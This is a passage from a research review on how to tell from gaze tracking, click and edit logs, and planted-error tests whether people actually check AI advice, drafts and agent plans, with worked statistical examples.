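In *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, Han, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) tracked participants' gaze and logged their actions. Fifty-six medical students and doctors judged whether each of 24 chest X-rays showed pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. Each X-ray came with advice presented as an AI's, which the researchers had written and made wrong in six cases. Half of the participants also had a "View evidence" button, which opened a card naming the part of the X-ray to check and the signs to look for. The card gave no diagnosis.

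Eye-tracking glasses recorded how often each participant's gaze moved between the advice and the X-ray. The web page logged whether the participant took at least one checking action: zooming in on the X-ray, inspecting part of it or opening the card (for those who had the button). The table covers only the cases with wrong advice. Two of its rows, acceptance after a logged check and rejection without one, were calculated by subtraction from the published percentages.

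| When the advice was wrong | No evidence card | Evidence card available |
|---|---|---|
| Gaze movements between advice and X-ray, per case | 6.04 | 8.52 |
| Time looking at the X-ray, per case | 4.26 s | 5.12 s |
| Accepted the advice, no logged check | 37.5% | 31.0% |
| Accepted the advice after a logged check | 11.3% | 12.5% |
| Rejected the advice, no logged check | 33.9% | 31.5% |
| Rejected the advice after a logged check | 17.3% | 25.0% |

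Participants without a card looked back and forth between the advice and the X-ray about six times per case, and looked at the X-ray for more than four seconds. The log alone would suggest that they checked nothing in 71% of cases, because it recorded them accepting wrong advice unchecked in 37.5% and rejecting it unchecked in 33.9%.

The published figures don't establish whether the people behind the 37.5% were checking with their eyes. Han and colleagues report gaze as an average over all the cases with wrong advice, without breaking it down by what the log recorded. The cases in the 37.5% may have had no gaze movements at all. The other cases would then need an average of 9.7 movements each, which is quite possible.

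The same arithmetic is more informative about the full 71% of cases without a logged check. If participants' gaze had moved between the two areas only in the other 29%, it would have moved about 21 times in each of those cases. At the average pace of 0.91 movements a second, that would have taken roughly all the time participants spent on all the cases. So people almost certainly looked back and forth in some cases without a logged check. The averages can't show how many, or whether participants accepted the wrong advice in any of them.

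Looking back and forth didn't guarantee a good decision. Participants rejected wrong advice 51.2% of the time without the card, close to chance, and 56.5% of the time with it. Han and colleagues don't treat this difference as evidence of better diagnosis.

When the advice was wrong, the card was associated with significantly more gaze movements and more time on the X-ray. But participants also took longer overall, so the share of time they spent on the X-ray barely changed. The card also told participants where to look, so they may have looked more partly because they were following that instruction. Han and colleagues add that frequent switching can be a sign of uncertainty or a more demanding interface.

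The log is a poor basis for comparing the two groups because opening the card counted as a check, and only one group could open it. If two participants looked at the same X-ray with equal care and one also opened the card for a second, the log would count only that one as having checked. Han and colleagues could not correct for this because the available data no longer separated the individual actions. Even with this bias in the card's favour, the drop from 37.5% to 31.0% could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.309). The gaze measure is fairer because both groups had the same two areas to look at.

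Participants' gaze also moved more when the advice was wrong than when it was right. Everyone got wrong advice on the same six X-rays, so the difference could be due to those X-rays being harder to read rather than to participants sensing the errors.

In eye-tracking studies, it matters whether people are looking at the evidence or at the AI. *Expert gaze as a usability indicator of medical AI decision support systems* tracked experts' gaze as they examined dental X-rays with and without AI support. With the AI, they typically spent 5.5 seconds looking at the software's interface, up from 2.3 without it. Their time on the X-ray went from 49 to 54 seconds, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If the study had measured only time on the interface, it would have found that attention more than doubled.

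### Intensive care

Nagendran and colleagues had 19 intensive care doctors treat six simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each doctor examined a patient dummy, a monitor and a paper chart, and then prescribed doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. A large screen next to the bed then showed an AI's recommended doses with four kinds of explanation, and the doctor could change the prescription. The researchers had invented the recommendations, and in two of the six cases the recommended doses were dangerously high or low.

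The doctors made an average of 962 fixations on the AI screen when the advice was unsafe and 704 when it was safe. Almost all of the difference came from looks at the recommendation. They fixated on each explanation about 94 times with unsafe advice and 75 times with safe advice, but this difference was not significant. Nagendran and colleagues found no sign that the doctors turned to the explanations to help them catch bad advice, which is how designers often hope people will use them.

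But the researchers acknowledge that 19 doctors were too few to detect a difference of this kind. The doctors fixated on the explanations about a quarter more often when the advice was unsafe, so the study doesn't show that doctors ignored the explanations. They also had little reason to look at them for longer when the advice was unsafe, because each patient's explanations were the same either way.

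After the experiment, the doctors rated how useful they had found each explanation. The ratings did not correlate with the number of fixations on any of the four explanations, which Nagendran and colleagues take as a warning against relying on self-reports alone. With 19 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.46 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate one. Fixations are also a questionable measure of usefulness, because a confusing paragraph may take more of them than a clear, helpful chart.

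*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) reports the same experiment again, so its gaze results are not an independent confirmation. It covers the decisions of all 38 doctors who took part, who said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. They said they would either stop or ask for a senior opinion on 92% of the unsafe ones.

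After seeing unsafe advice, the doctors did not look back at the chart, the monitor or the patient more than they did after safe advice. Festor and colleagues interpret this as showing that the doctors made no outward attempt to "debug" the recommendation. But the doctors had examined the patient and chosen their own doses minutes earlier. A doctor who remembered prescribing a small dose could reject an enormous one from the AI without looking at the chart again. Eye tracking can therefore also miss checks that people make from memory.

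The eye-tracking glasses produced usable data for only half of the 38 doctors. For the others, the glasses couldn't detect their pupils, the calibration failed or the connection dropped. Festor and colleagues found no evidence that this biased the sample, but senior doctors made up 32% of those with gaze data and 55% of all participants. A gap that large would arise by chance about 1% of the time. Junior doctors asked for a second opinion in 70% of cases, compared with 28% for seniors. The gaze results may therefore describe juniors better than seniors.

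Such glasses film whatever is in front of the wearer. Nagendran and colleagues note that hospitals using them on real wards would also have to address the privacy of the patients and staff recorded.

### Code with an AI label

Khojah and colleagues asked 32 software practitioners to review four short Python files. In two of the files, they labeled some of the code as the work of CodeForgeAI, an AI tool that didn't exist. People had written all of the code. Each segment had the label for some reviewers and not for others, so differences in the code itself can't explain the results.

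Reviewers fixated longer on code with the label, particularly when the code was complex. They spent about 15 seconds on a six-line segment with nested conditions when it had no label, and five seconds more when it did. For a 25-line segment, the label added about 15 seconds, or 60%. It made no meaningful difference for very short code.

Khojah and colleagues used the length of people's saccades, or jumps of the eye, to measure how thoroughly they scanned the code. Short jumps suggest line-by-line reading, and long ones suggest skimming. The jumps averaged about 85 to 110 pixels whether or not the code had the label. The researchers concluded that reviewers had spent more time on the labelled code without reviewing it more thoroughly.

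Many reviewers had a different impression, saying in interviews that they had been more thorough with the labelled code. However, 20 of the 32 said that their approach and criteria had not changed. One test manager reported trusting AI code more than human code and not paying much attention to it unless there was time to spare. The manager looked at the labelled segments for longer, but this compares two different files, one of which may have needed more reading.

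The reviewers who felt more thorough may have been right. Someone who reads a function line by line twice has reviewed it more thoroughly than someone who reads it once, even though their eye jumps are the same length. The researchers planted faults in the code, but they told participants that they wouldn't assess performance, and they didn't measure how many faults people found, so the study can't show whether the extra time was useful.

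The label also included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code. Fourteen reviewers said they used the prompt, and seven of them treated it at least partly as a requirement to check the code against. Their eyes went back and forth between the prompt and the code. Reviewers may therefore have spent some of the extra time comparing the two, which is closer to verification than a vague suspicion of AI would be.

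In an earlier experiment, reported in *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave 28 people faulty code from GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, and told half of them where it came from. Those who knew did find and repair errors more successfully. They also searched more and reported a heavier mental workload. Participants could edit the code and ask Copilot for help, so they had more ways to act on a suspicion than Khojah and colleagues' reviewers did.

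People can also be unaware of what influences their reviewing when no AI is involved. In *An Eye for Trust* (Yabesi, Amini and colleagues, 2026), 37 students reviewed code changes that the researchers had randomly marked as high or low priority.

Reviewers spent more time and visual effort on high-priority changes, yet said priority had not influenced their decisions. Their decisions to accept a change did not differ with its priority, but they were wrong about how they had reviewed the code. The paper's description of its methods is partly mixed up with that of another experiment, so the details are less reliable.

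Everyone in these experiments knew that an eye tracker was recording them, and Khojah and colleagues acknowledge that people may behave differently when observed. A reviewer who would normally approve a change after a glance may read all of it with a researcher in the room, so the recorded times may not reflect how long developers look at AI code on an ordinary working day. The comparison between labelled and unlabelled code is much less affected, because the same people reviewed both under observation.

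### When the display leads the eye

Chatbots often reveal their answers piece by piece, which also affects where people look. Su and colleagues showed 53 programmers three short Java programs, each displayed in a different way. One appeared all at once, another appeared character by character, and the third appeared in meaningful units, with the outline of a loop or function before its details. After excluding incomplete recordings, the researchers had gaze data from 44 people.

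When code appeared progressively, people made fewer but longer fixations. They moved on to the next line more often and went back to earlier lines less. Su and colleagues suggest that people were paying more sustained attention to detail, and several participants said the progressive display made them read everything. But people may also have fixated longer because they were waiting for the next piece of code to appear. Going back to earlier lines is part of checking whether a program is consistent, so a display that discourages it could make verification harder.

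Revealing code in meaningful units led to longer fixations than revealing it character by character, but average scores on the comprehension quizzes were almost the same, at 5.00 and 4.93. The researchers think the quizzes may have been too easy to show a difference in understanding.

The display was also unusually slow. It showed a new token (a word or symbol) every 200 to 340 milliseconds so that people could keep up, whereas the GPT-5 models that the researchers used for comparison produced about 99 tokens a second, 20 to 34 times as fast. In interviews, 60% of participants said that with real AI tools they wait until the code is complete before reading it. Their logged reading time would therefore include time spent waiting for the code to finish.

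### Calibrating a click log with gaze

A company can't track the eyes of all its users, but a small gaze study could make its existing log more informative. The correction formula for click rates needs to know how often readers click and how often non-readers do. To estimate both for the office manager's plan panel, the company could proceed as follows:

1. Define "reading the plan" in terms of gaze before collecting any data, for example as fixations on at least three-quarters of its lines.
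2. Recruit a random sample of real users and let them do their usual work in the usual interface, while an eye tracker and the ordinary log run on the same clock.
3. Use the gaze data to sort these users into readers and non-readers, and count how many in each group clicked.
4. Put the two click rates into the formula to correct the click rate in the full log.

The same study can show whether another entry in the log would work better than clicks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the gaze data identify 120 readers and 80 non-readers. Eighteen readers (15%) and four non-readers (5%) click in the panel. But 108 readers (90%) and 24 non-readers (30%) keep the plan on screen for at least two minutes. If 57% of a million users in the full log keep it open that long, the formula gives

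(0.57 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 45%

as the share who read the plan, with a 95% margin of error of about 10 percentage points. A click rate of 9.5% would give the same estimate, but with a margin of about 39 points, because readers and non-readers differ so little in how often they click. The company would do better to calibrate time on screen.

Observation distorts the results less here than in an ordinary gaze study. If the eye tracker makes more people read the plan, the sample will contain too many readers, but the formula uses only how readers and non-readers behave in the log, not the share of readers in the sample. The calibration fails if observation also changes that behaviour, for instance if readers linger because someone is recording them. The company could look for signs of this by comparing each participant's log from the study with their log from ordinary weeks.

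Existing gaze studies are mostly too small for the purpose. Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, used 180 chest X-rays but only three radiologists. The many recorded fixations therefore reflect the habits of three people, and adding more X-rays wouldn't change that. Larger sets of paired mouse and eye-movement data would help. *A Versatile Dataset of Mouse and Eye Movements* (2025) provides such data for search results pages, though error rates from a search page may not apply to a plan panel.

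Calibrating a log against gaze data also can't make it a measure of understanding. The company could define checking more strictly, as looking back and forth between the plan and the database, but the doctors and students who did this with the advice and the X-ray still accepted wrong advice about half the time.

Mei and colleagues calibrated their log against the quiz on participants' own drafts, a measure closer to understanding. They trained software to predict from mouse and keyboard records which facts a person would recognise. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates for recognised and unrecognised facts, was 81%, compared with 50% for guessing. Returning to a passage, revising it and checking it between the chat and the draft were especially informative. But the participants had to produce at least 1,500 characters of text and use an external mouse, so their logs contained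 plenty of activity to learn from. The office manager approved her plan without touching the panel, so her log would contain little that such software could use beyond the three minutes the plan was on her screen.

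## Edits to the output as a sign of checking

The office manager approved her plan without changing a word. Suppose instead that one step had told the agent to keep the newest record for each customer, and she had changed "newest" to "oldest" before approving. The log would contain both words and the time of the edit. She could hardly have done that without reading the sentence, so the edit is much stronger evidence of reading than a click in the panel or three minutes on screen. It also shows what she disagreed with.

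The edit isn't evidence that she read the other steps, or that "oldest" is the right choice. Someone may also read a plan, agree with it and change nothing, so a missing edit, like a missing click, doesn't show that the plan went unread. The prototype in *Living Dashboards* (2026) relied on mouse activity, so it "withered" charts that people were still comparing by eye.

### Measuring an edit

The simplest measure is whether the user changed anything. Edit distance measures how much they changed. It is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. Take these two versions of a step, counting in words:

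- Draft: Delete all duplicate records
- Final: Merge only exact duplicate records

Replacing "Delete" with "Merge", replacing "all" with "only" and inserting "exact" gives an edit distance of 3. The final version has three new words, so fewer changes wouldn't be enough. Edit distance doesn't measure how much an edit matters. Changing "newest" to "oldest" has a distance of only 1, but it reverses which records are kept.

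Other measures describe how much of the AI's text a person keeps. *AI Personalization Paradox* (2026), a study of people who read and then wrote with AI suggestions, uses three ratios. Suppose an AI offers ten passages and a writer accepts six, which contain 300 words in total. She revises 60 of those words and hands in a 480-word text, in which 240 words are still the AI's.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
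|---|---|---|
| Acceptance ratio | Passages accepted ÷ passages offered | 6 ÷ 10 = 60% |
| Revision intensity | Words revised ÷ AI words accepted | 60 ÷ 300 = 20% |
| AI reliance | AI words remaining ÷ words in the final text | 240 ÷ 480 = 50% |

If she then wrote another 480 words of her own, her AI reliance would fall to 25%, although she had not looked at the AI's passages again.

These numbers don't show what kind of changes people made. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* criticizes earlier evaluations of AI-written medical notes for giving each note an overall similarity score without showing what the clinician changed.

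In *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Da Silva, Hazra and colleagues (2026) sorted edits by kind in 869 sessions in which people with relevant expertise revised abstracts of computer science papers. Some abstracts were the originals and others were AI-written versions. The keystroke logs contained 236,033 edits, or about 270 per session. The researchers first grouped the edits into 3,941 bursts, starting a new burst when the person paused for more than two seconds or moved to a distant part of the text. Software then clustered the bursts by their pauses, cursor movements, operations and the amount of text affected. The researchers named the clusters by hand and sorted them into four families: expansion (28% of bursts), pruning (23%), substitution (30%) and restructuring (19%).

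These labels describe what people did to the text, and Da Silva and colleagues deliberately avoided inferring what those people were thinking. A substitution may correct a false claim or swap one synonym for another, so an analyst studying verification still has to read the change.

### A hundred drafts

An invented example shows how much an edit rate can mislead. An employee receives 100 AI drafts, 20 of which contain an error. She reads 70% of the drafts, corrects 80% of the errors in those she reads, and restyles 10% of the correct drafts she reads. She changes no other drafts.

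She therefore reads 14 of the faulty drafts and corrects 11.2 of them on average. She also reads 56 correct drafts and restyles 5.6. In total she edits 16.8 drafts, or about 17%. In general,

edit rate = r × [p·d + (1 − p)·s]

where *r* is the share of drafts she reads, *p* the share that contain an error, *d* the share of errors she corrects in drafts she reads, and *s* the share of correct drafts she restyles.

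Now suppose the AI improves and only 5 drafts contain an error. Her edit rate falls to about 9%, although she reads as much as before and is just as good at finding errors. The rate would fall almost as far if the AI stayed the same and she read only 40% of the drafts.

| Out of 100 drafts | Original AI, 70% read | Better AI, 70% read | Original AI, 40% read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts with an error | 20 | 5 | 20 |
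| Errors corrected | 11.2 | 2.8 | 6.4 |
| Correct drafts restyled | 5.6 | 6.7 | 3.2 |
| Drafts edited | 16.8 | 9.5 | 9.6 |
| Errors left in | 8.8 | 2.2 | 13.6 |

A manager who saw only the edit rate couldn't tell the better AI from the neglectful employee, even though six times as many errors get through with the neglectful employee. A single unedited draft is also hard to interpret. When the employee reads 70% of the original AI's drafts, they leave 83.2 of every 100 unedited but have read 53.2 of those, so there is still a 64% chance that they read any given unedited draft.

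Knowing the kind of edit would help, because restyling is a better guide to how much the employee reads than corrections are, provided her habits stay the same. She restyles slightly more drafts when the AI improves, because more of them are correct, but far fewer when she reads less. If the AI learned to imitate her style, restyling would become a less reliable guide, because she would restyle less while reading just as much.

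As with clicks, the edit rate is a reliable minimum for the share of drafts read only if nobody edits a draft without reading it. If she also pasted her usual greeting at the top of 15 of the 30 drafts she didn't read, her edit rate would rise from 17% to 32%. A spelling tool that changes words automatically could also raise the rate, unless the log separates its changes from hers.

### Low edit rates in practice

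*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-month pilot in California in which 31 doctors used a tool that listens to a visit and drafts the note. In the 960 individual notes with edit figures, doctors changed a median of 9% of the words and left 14.9% of the notes untouched. The average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% across doctors.

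Taylor and colleagues use the amount of editing as a secondary indicator of note quality. They also propose tracking heavily edited and unedited notes over time to detect changes in doctors' vigilance. Both uses are reasonable, but a drop in editing could mean either that the notes have improved or that doctors have stopped reading them.

The pilot also suggests that doctors edit many notes that contain no error. They rated 356 drafts for omissions, invented content and other safety problems, and found none in 68%. Doctors left only 14.9% of all notes unedited, so if the rated drafts were typical, they edited at least 53% of all notes without having found such a problem. That would be at least 78% of the faultless notes, compared with one in ten in the example above. The ear, nose and throat specialists changed a median of 34.4% of the words, about four times as much as the family doctors,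 yet reported no problem in any of the 26 drafts they rated. There were only three of these specialists, so the difference may reflect little more than how they like their notes to look.

These percentages also depend on the formula used. The tool's vendor divided the number of edits by the length of the finished note. If a doctor cut a 200-word draft to 50 words, the 150 deletions would come to 300% by this formula, but only 75% if divided by the length of the draft.

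*DietGlance* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which smart glasses photograph meals and an AI lists the foods, which the wearer can then correct. Over four weeks, 16 people recorded 821 meals and snacks and made 105 corrections, about one for every eight. The researchers say this low number reflects the system's reliable performance, but it could equally reflect errors that the wearers didn't notice or bother to fix.

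The rest of the log data is inconclusive. Participants opened their results about 19 times each in the first week and nine times in the second, but changed and deleted fewer foods in the first week, so corrections didn't simply follow how often people looked. Participants' ratings of the food identification also declined over the study, which Jiang and colleagues attributed to more varied meals, so later records may have needed more correction. The researchers also excluded visits shorter than three seconds, because looking at the meal log or the main nutrient values takes about that long. Some of those visits may have been checks that led to no edit because the person glanced at the list and found it right.

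### Edits that leave the error in

Researchers can test whether edits remove errors by using drafts whose errors they already know. Biro and colleagues published such a test in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. In a simulation, twenty primary care doctors reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained a planted error. One gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. Another attributed a child's symptoms to a stomach bug when they pointed to a dangerous complication of diabetes.

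According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, at least 65% of the doctors missed each error, and between 35% and 45% sent the faulty replies without edits. For each faulty reply, then, at least 13 doctors left the error in but no more than nine sent the reply unedited, so at least four must have edited the reply without correcting the error.

PcMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* adds that the doctors missed two-thirds of the faulty replies on average. Together, the two sets of figures imply that 42% to 47% of the faulty replies that doctors edited still contained the error, so it would be a mistake to count every edit as a successful check.

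In this experiment, however, a missing edit shows conclusively that an error went uncorrected, because a faulty reply sent unedited still contains its error, whether or not the doctor read it. A missing edit is much less informative in ordinary work, where nobody knows in advance which drafts are faulty.

The simulation can't show how often doctors send unedited replies in their own practice. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in live pilots used few of the AI's drafts and had to edit nearly all the ones they used. The simulation gave all 20 doctors the same drafts, but doctors who can ignore a draft may use only the ones they are willing to work on.

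Some errors are also harder to find by editing. A reader can see a wrong vaccination date, but nothing on the page marks a missing warning. *For the record*, a review of AI tools for clinical notes, says that omissions may be especially hard to identify for this reason. Medical Economics reports that only five of the 20 doctors flagged the reply about the child. The same difficulty may explain why the people using Jiang and colleagues' glasses deleted 32 foods but added only 11, though the AI may have listed too many.

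Editing can work much better than it did in the simulation. *For the record* cites a study in which human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Such figures come from comparing errors before and after review, and a count of edits can't replace that comparison.

Many edits don't guarantee an improvement either. Before editing, the AI abstracts in Da Silva and colleagues' data had clearer sentences than the human ones but were less coherent as a whole. Both differences remained after editing, although participants had a financial incentive to get their versions past reviewers. The researchers calculated clarity and coherence from the language of the abstracts, so the result doesn't show whether people found factual mistakes. They also found that editing helped the weakest passages most and tended to make the strongest ones worse.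 Part of that pattern may be a statistical effect, since extreme scores tend to move towards the average after almost any change.

People's beliefs about a text also influence how they edit it. Among participants with at least a master's degree, disclosing that an AI had written the abstract lowered the share of restructuring by 16 percentage points and raised the share of substitution by 19. If a company added an "AI-generated" label to its drafts, an analyst who saw this shift in the logs might wrongly conclude that the drafts had improved or that staff had become less thorough.

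### Typing effort and mental effort

Researchers who study the correction of machine translation, known as post-editing, have long distinguished temporal effort (time), technical effort (the changes a translator makes) and cognitive effort (the mental work). *Time Is Effort* (2025) reviews the usual measures, which are edit distance and keystrokes for technical effort, and pauses, eye movements and thinking aloud for cognitive effort.

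*Assessing Post-editing Effort in the English-Hindi Direction* (2021) uses keystrokes as the technical measure. Translators typed 1.33 keystrokes for each character of the English text when they translated it themselves, and 0.54 when they corrected a machine translation, a reduction of 59%. This doesn't mean that they thought 59% less, because a translator can spend a minute carefully comparing a sentence with the original and decide that it is right without pressing a key. *Translator2Vec* (2019) cites earlier work that found edit-based scores limited as a measure of cognitive effort and suggested editing time instead, though a long editing time is also ambiguous.

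An edit log can leave out much of what people do while editing. In the abstracts that Da Silva and colleagues studied, the median burst of editing lasted 16 seconds, and the median pause before a burst was 34 seconds. The keystroke log records the bursts in great detail but contains very little about the pauses, when people may have been rereading the abstract, planning the next change or looking at their phones.

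*QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) measured both how much translators edited and whether they caught known errors. In the main part of the study, 24 professionals corrected machine translations of the same English texts, 12 working in Italian and 12 in Dutch. Most translators saw highlights on words that might be wrong. The researchers had planted 13 serious errors, for example by removing a "not" or swapping two numbers.

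| | Without highlights | With highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the text edited, Italian | 5% | 12–16% |
| Share of the text edited, Dutch | 14% | 9–11% |
| Planted errors fixed, both languages together | 44% | 60–63% |

The ranges cover three ways of choosing the highlights. Judged by the amount of editing, highlights made the Italian translators more thorough and the Dutch translators less so. The results on planted errors suggest that highlights helped overall, but Sarti and colleagues report them only for both languages combined, so the Dutch translators may have benefited less. Each condition had just three translators per language, and whether a passage was left unedited depended strongly on the translator.

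Without highlights, the Dutch translators changed nearly three times as much of the text as the Italian ones, even though the researchers judged the two sets of translations comparable in quality. A company that set one minimum edit rate for all its reviewers would mostly measure such differences between people and languages. Translators were also poor judges of what had affected them. Most of those who worked with highlights said the highlights hadn't influenced their editing or helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed.

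### Similarity to the AI's text

When no record of the editing exists, researchers can compare the finished text with the AI's suggestion. In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, Welzel and Vincent (2026) asked 47 people to complete two writing tasks about a short story by O. Henry, with or without an AI suggestion. They measured how closely each response matched the suggestion in wording, structure, meaning and sentiment.

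Two people who write about the same story will use some of the same words even if neither has seen the AI's text. Welzel and Vincent therefore scored how similar every response was to the same AI suggestion, including responses by people who hadn't seen it. If, hypothetically, those people matched 30% of its wording and people who had seen it matched 50%, only the difference of 20 percentage points would be a sign of the AI's influence. In the experiment, people who saw a complete AI answer wrote responses more similar to it in wording and sentiment.

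This design can show that people used the AI's text, but not that they used it uncritically. Welzel and Vincent had checked the suggestions for accuracy in advance, so even a participant who verified every sentence would have had good reason to keep the text. Low similarity is no better as evidence of checking, because a writer can replace nearly every word of a false claim and still repeat it.

### Changes made through the AI

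Many people correct an AI's output by asking the AI to change it. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a research interface for web agents in which users can edit the agent's plan directly or send a message, and execution begins only when they accept the plan. The paper gives the example of a user who wants a charger for a Microsoft laptop. The agent plans to look on Amazon, but the user knows that only Microsoft's own site officially sells it. If she says so in the chat, she has read the plan and improved it, but a log of direct edits won't record her correction.

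Direct edits to plans were rare in Felder and colleagues' experiment, as in other studies. Only two of Kumar and colleagues' 24 participants edited the spreadsheet agent's plan directly, and most gave their requirements through the chat. In the laboratory study of *Cocoa* (2024), a document editor in which people and an agent share a plan, users edited 28 steps and left most of the agent's steps unchanged. The researchers warned that such counts may not fully describe users' behaviour, and they analysed videos of the sessions to find out why users acted as they did.

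Comparing successive versions of the plan doesn't solve the problem. If the office manager wrote "keep the oldest record instead" and the agent reworded half the plan in reply, the edit distance would be hundreds of words, and the agent would have written almost all of them. An analyst would have to match each request to the change it caused. Counting the requests is no better. Dissanayake and colleagues point out that even a long exchange may consist of automatic requests for corrections.

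An edit count also means something different when an AI helps with the editing. *Editable XAI* (2026) tested explanations of an AI's decisions and let users rewrite the explanations. People who edited alone made an average of 14.05 changes, and those with an AI assistant made 9.00. The researchers list these counts under "user engagement", but they interpret the lower one as a sign of more efficient editing. Both interpretations may be right, but the count can't show whether people with the assistant did less typing or gave the explanations less thought.

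Changing a plan doesn't always mean correcting a mistake. In *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025), users could rewrite the messages that AI agents sent one another and run the task again. Of 24 such edits, 14 made the instructions more specific. The others simplified the instructions or changed the plan's goal. The researchers describe these edits as a way to test what would have happened with a different plan. A user who experiments like this is clearly involved in the work but may not think the original was wrong.

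### Accepting first and checking later

People sometimes accept an AI's output to examine it in place. A programmer may accept a suggested line of code, run the program and then rewrite the line. Researchers would count this as uncritical use if their log stopped at the acceptance.

Some practitioners interviewed by Felder and colleagues accepted plans without fully understanding them, often because they could undo the resulting changes or expected to inspect the result. Code that runs can be easier to test than a plan, but not reading the plan can waste time. One practitioner said that reading a section they had skipped would have saved 30 minutes during deployment.

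Software has to keep tracking accepted text to detect later checks. It could save the text when the user accepts it and compare it with the current version after a minute, an hour and a day. If a programmer accepts 20 lines and has changed six of them by the next day, the changes suggest that she returned to the code, but not that all six were wrong. The requirements may have changed, or she may have renamed a variable throughout the file. The 14 unchanged lines may include some that she tested carefully and others that she never looked at again. Records of the tests she ran in between would help distinguish these cases.

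Checking afterwards also depends on being able to undo the result. The office manager could approve her plan unread and inspect the database later if the agent first made a backup. If the agent deleted the records permanently, editing the plan after approval would not bring them back.

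## Planted errors and questions put to the user

Clicks, time, gaze and edits show what the office manager did with her plan, but not whether she would have noticed an error in it. Her company could test that by giving staff some plans with planted errors, such as a step that keeps the oldest record for each customer when the request was to keep the newest.

Suppose staff review 50 such plans and reject or correct 30 of them. They have caught 60% of the errors, with a 95% interval of roughly 46% to 72%. If five people reviewed ten plans each, the uncertainty would be greater, because one careless person could account for ten of the results.

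Planted errors measure the result of checking, which is whether the person finds the error. Someone who spots it at a glance scores the same as someone who finds it after searching the database for ten minutes, and neither has to click in the plan. The wrong diagnoses in AutoCAMS, the unsuitable lines of code in Clover and the faulty replies to patients were planted errors.

### Why false alarms matter

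A high catch rate doesn't prove that someone can tell good plans from bad ones. As *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) points out, a person can catch every error by rejecting every plan, unless false alarms are penalized or limited. Researchers therefore have to include correct plans and measure how often people reject them. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies signal detection theory, which combines the catch rate and the false alarm rate, to people who oversee AI.

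The theory assumes that every plan strikes the reviewer as more or less suspicious. Faulty plans seem more suspicious on average, but the two kinds overlap. The reviewer rejects any plan that seems more suspicious than a personal threshold. The measure d′ (pronounced "d-prime") is the distance between the average faulty plan and the average correct one, in standard deviations:

d′ = z(share of errors caught) − z(share of correct plans rejected)

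Here z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 60% becomes 0.25 and 10% becomes −1.28. A reviewer who catches 60% of errors and rejects 10% of correct plans has a d′ of 0.25 + 1.28, or about 1.5. That reviewer would pick out the faulty plan about 86% of the time when shown one faulty plan and one correct one. Psychologists call d′ "sensitivity", but the word has a different meaning for medical tests.

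The criterion *c* measures the threshold and equals minus half the sum of the two z values. A positive *c* means the reviewer leans towards accepting. The reviewers in this table are invented.

| Reviewer | Errors caught | Correct plans rejected | d′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leans towards accepting | 60% | 10% | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Equally discerning but more suspicious | 84% | 30% | 1.5 | −0.2 |
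| Less discerning and very suspicious | 90% | 60% | 1.0 | −0.8 |
| Rejects everything | 100% | 100% | 0 | −2.3 |

The reviewer who rejects everything would rank first by errors caught. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) warns that a test which scores only caught errors "rewards suspicion", and recommends placing true but surprising statements beside the errors. Rates of 0% and 100% have infinite z values, so the paper also gives the usual remedy, which is to add 0.5 to the count and 1 to the number of items. With 50 faulty and 50 correct plans, both rates in the last row become 50.5/51, so d′ is still zero.

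False alarms matter more in ordinary work, where most plans are correct. If 20 of 1,000 plans are faulty, the first reviewer in the table catches 12 of them and rejects 98 correct ones. Only about one rejection in nine is justified, and a reviewer who learns this may stop rejecting plans.

A catch rate also depends on which errors the researchers plant. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI's ratings of teaching videos, some of which the researchers had altered. The experts disagreed with 44% of the altered ratings and 10% of the correct ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.1. They caught 29% of two-point errors, 41% of three-point errors and 55% of four-point errors. A company could therefore raise its catch rate by planting errors that are easier to notice.

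### A faster interface that caught no more errors

Researchers can also use the AI's own mistakes if they know the right answer. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues did this in three studies of Magentic-UI, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

In the first study, participants ran tasks with the agent, such as working out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts at this task produced a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Three of the participants noticed, but none of them found the correct answer.

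The next study tested three ways of summarising the agent's record. Participants recognised wrong answers as wrong 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's actions, 52% with text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each type of summary was tested on different tasks, which may explain some of the gap. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable.

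For the last study, the researchers built an interface that linked such a checklist to the agent's steps and screenshots. Participants judged four finished answers with this interface and four with the ordinary record. Half the answers were wrong.

The researchers report differences as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a small correction for sample size. Participants who caught an error averaged 271 seconds with the ordinary record and 230 with the new interface. The difference of 41 seconds is two-thirds of the standard deviation, which was about 62 seconds, and the correction brings *g* to −0.65. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

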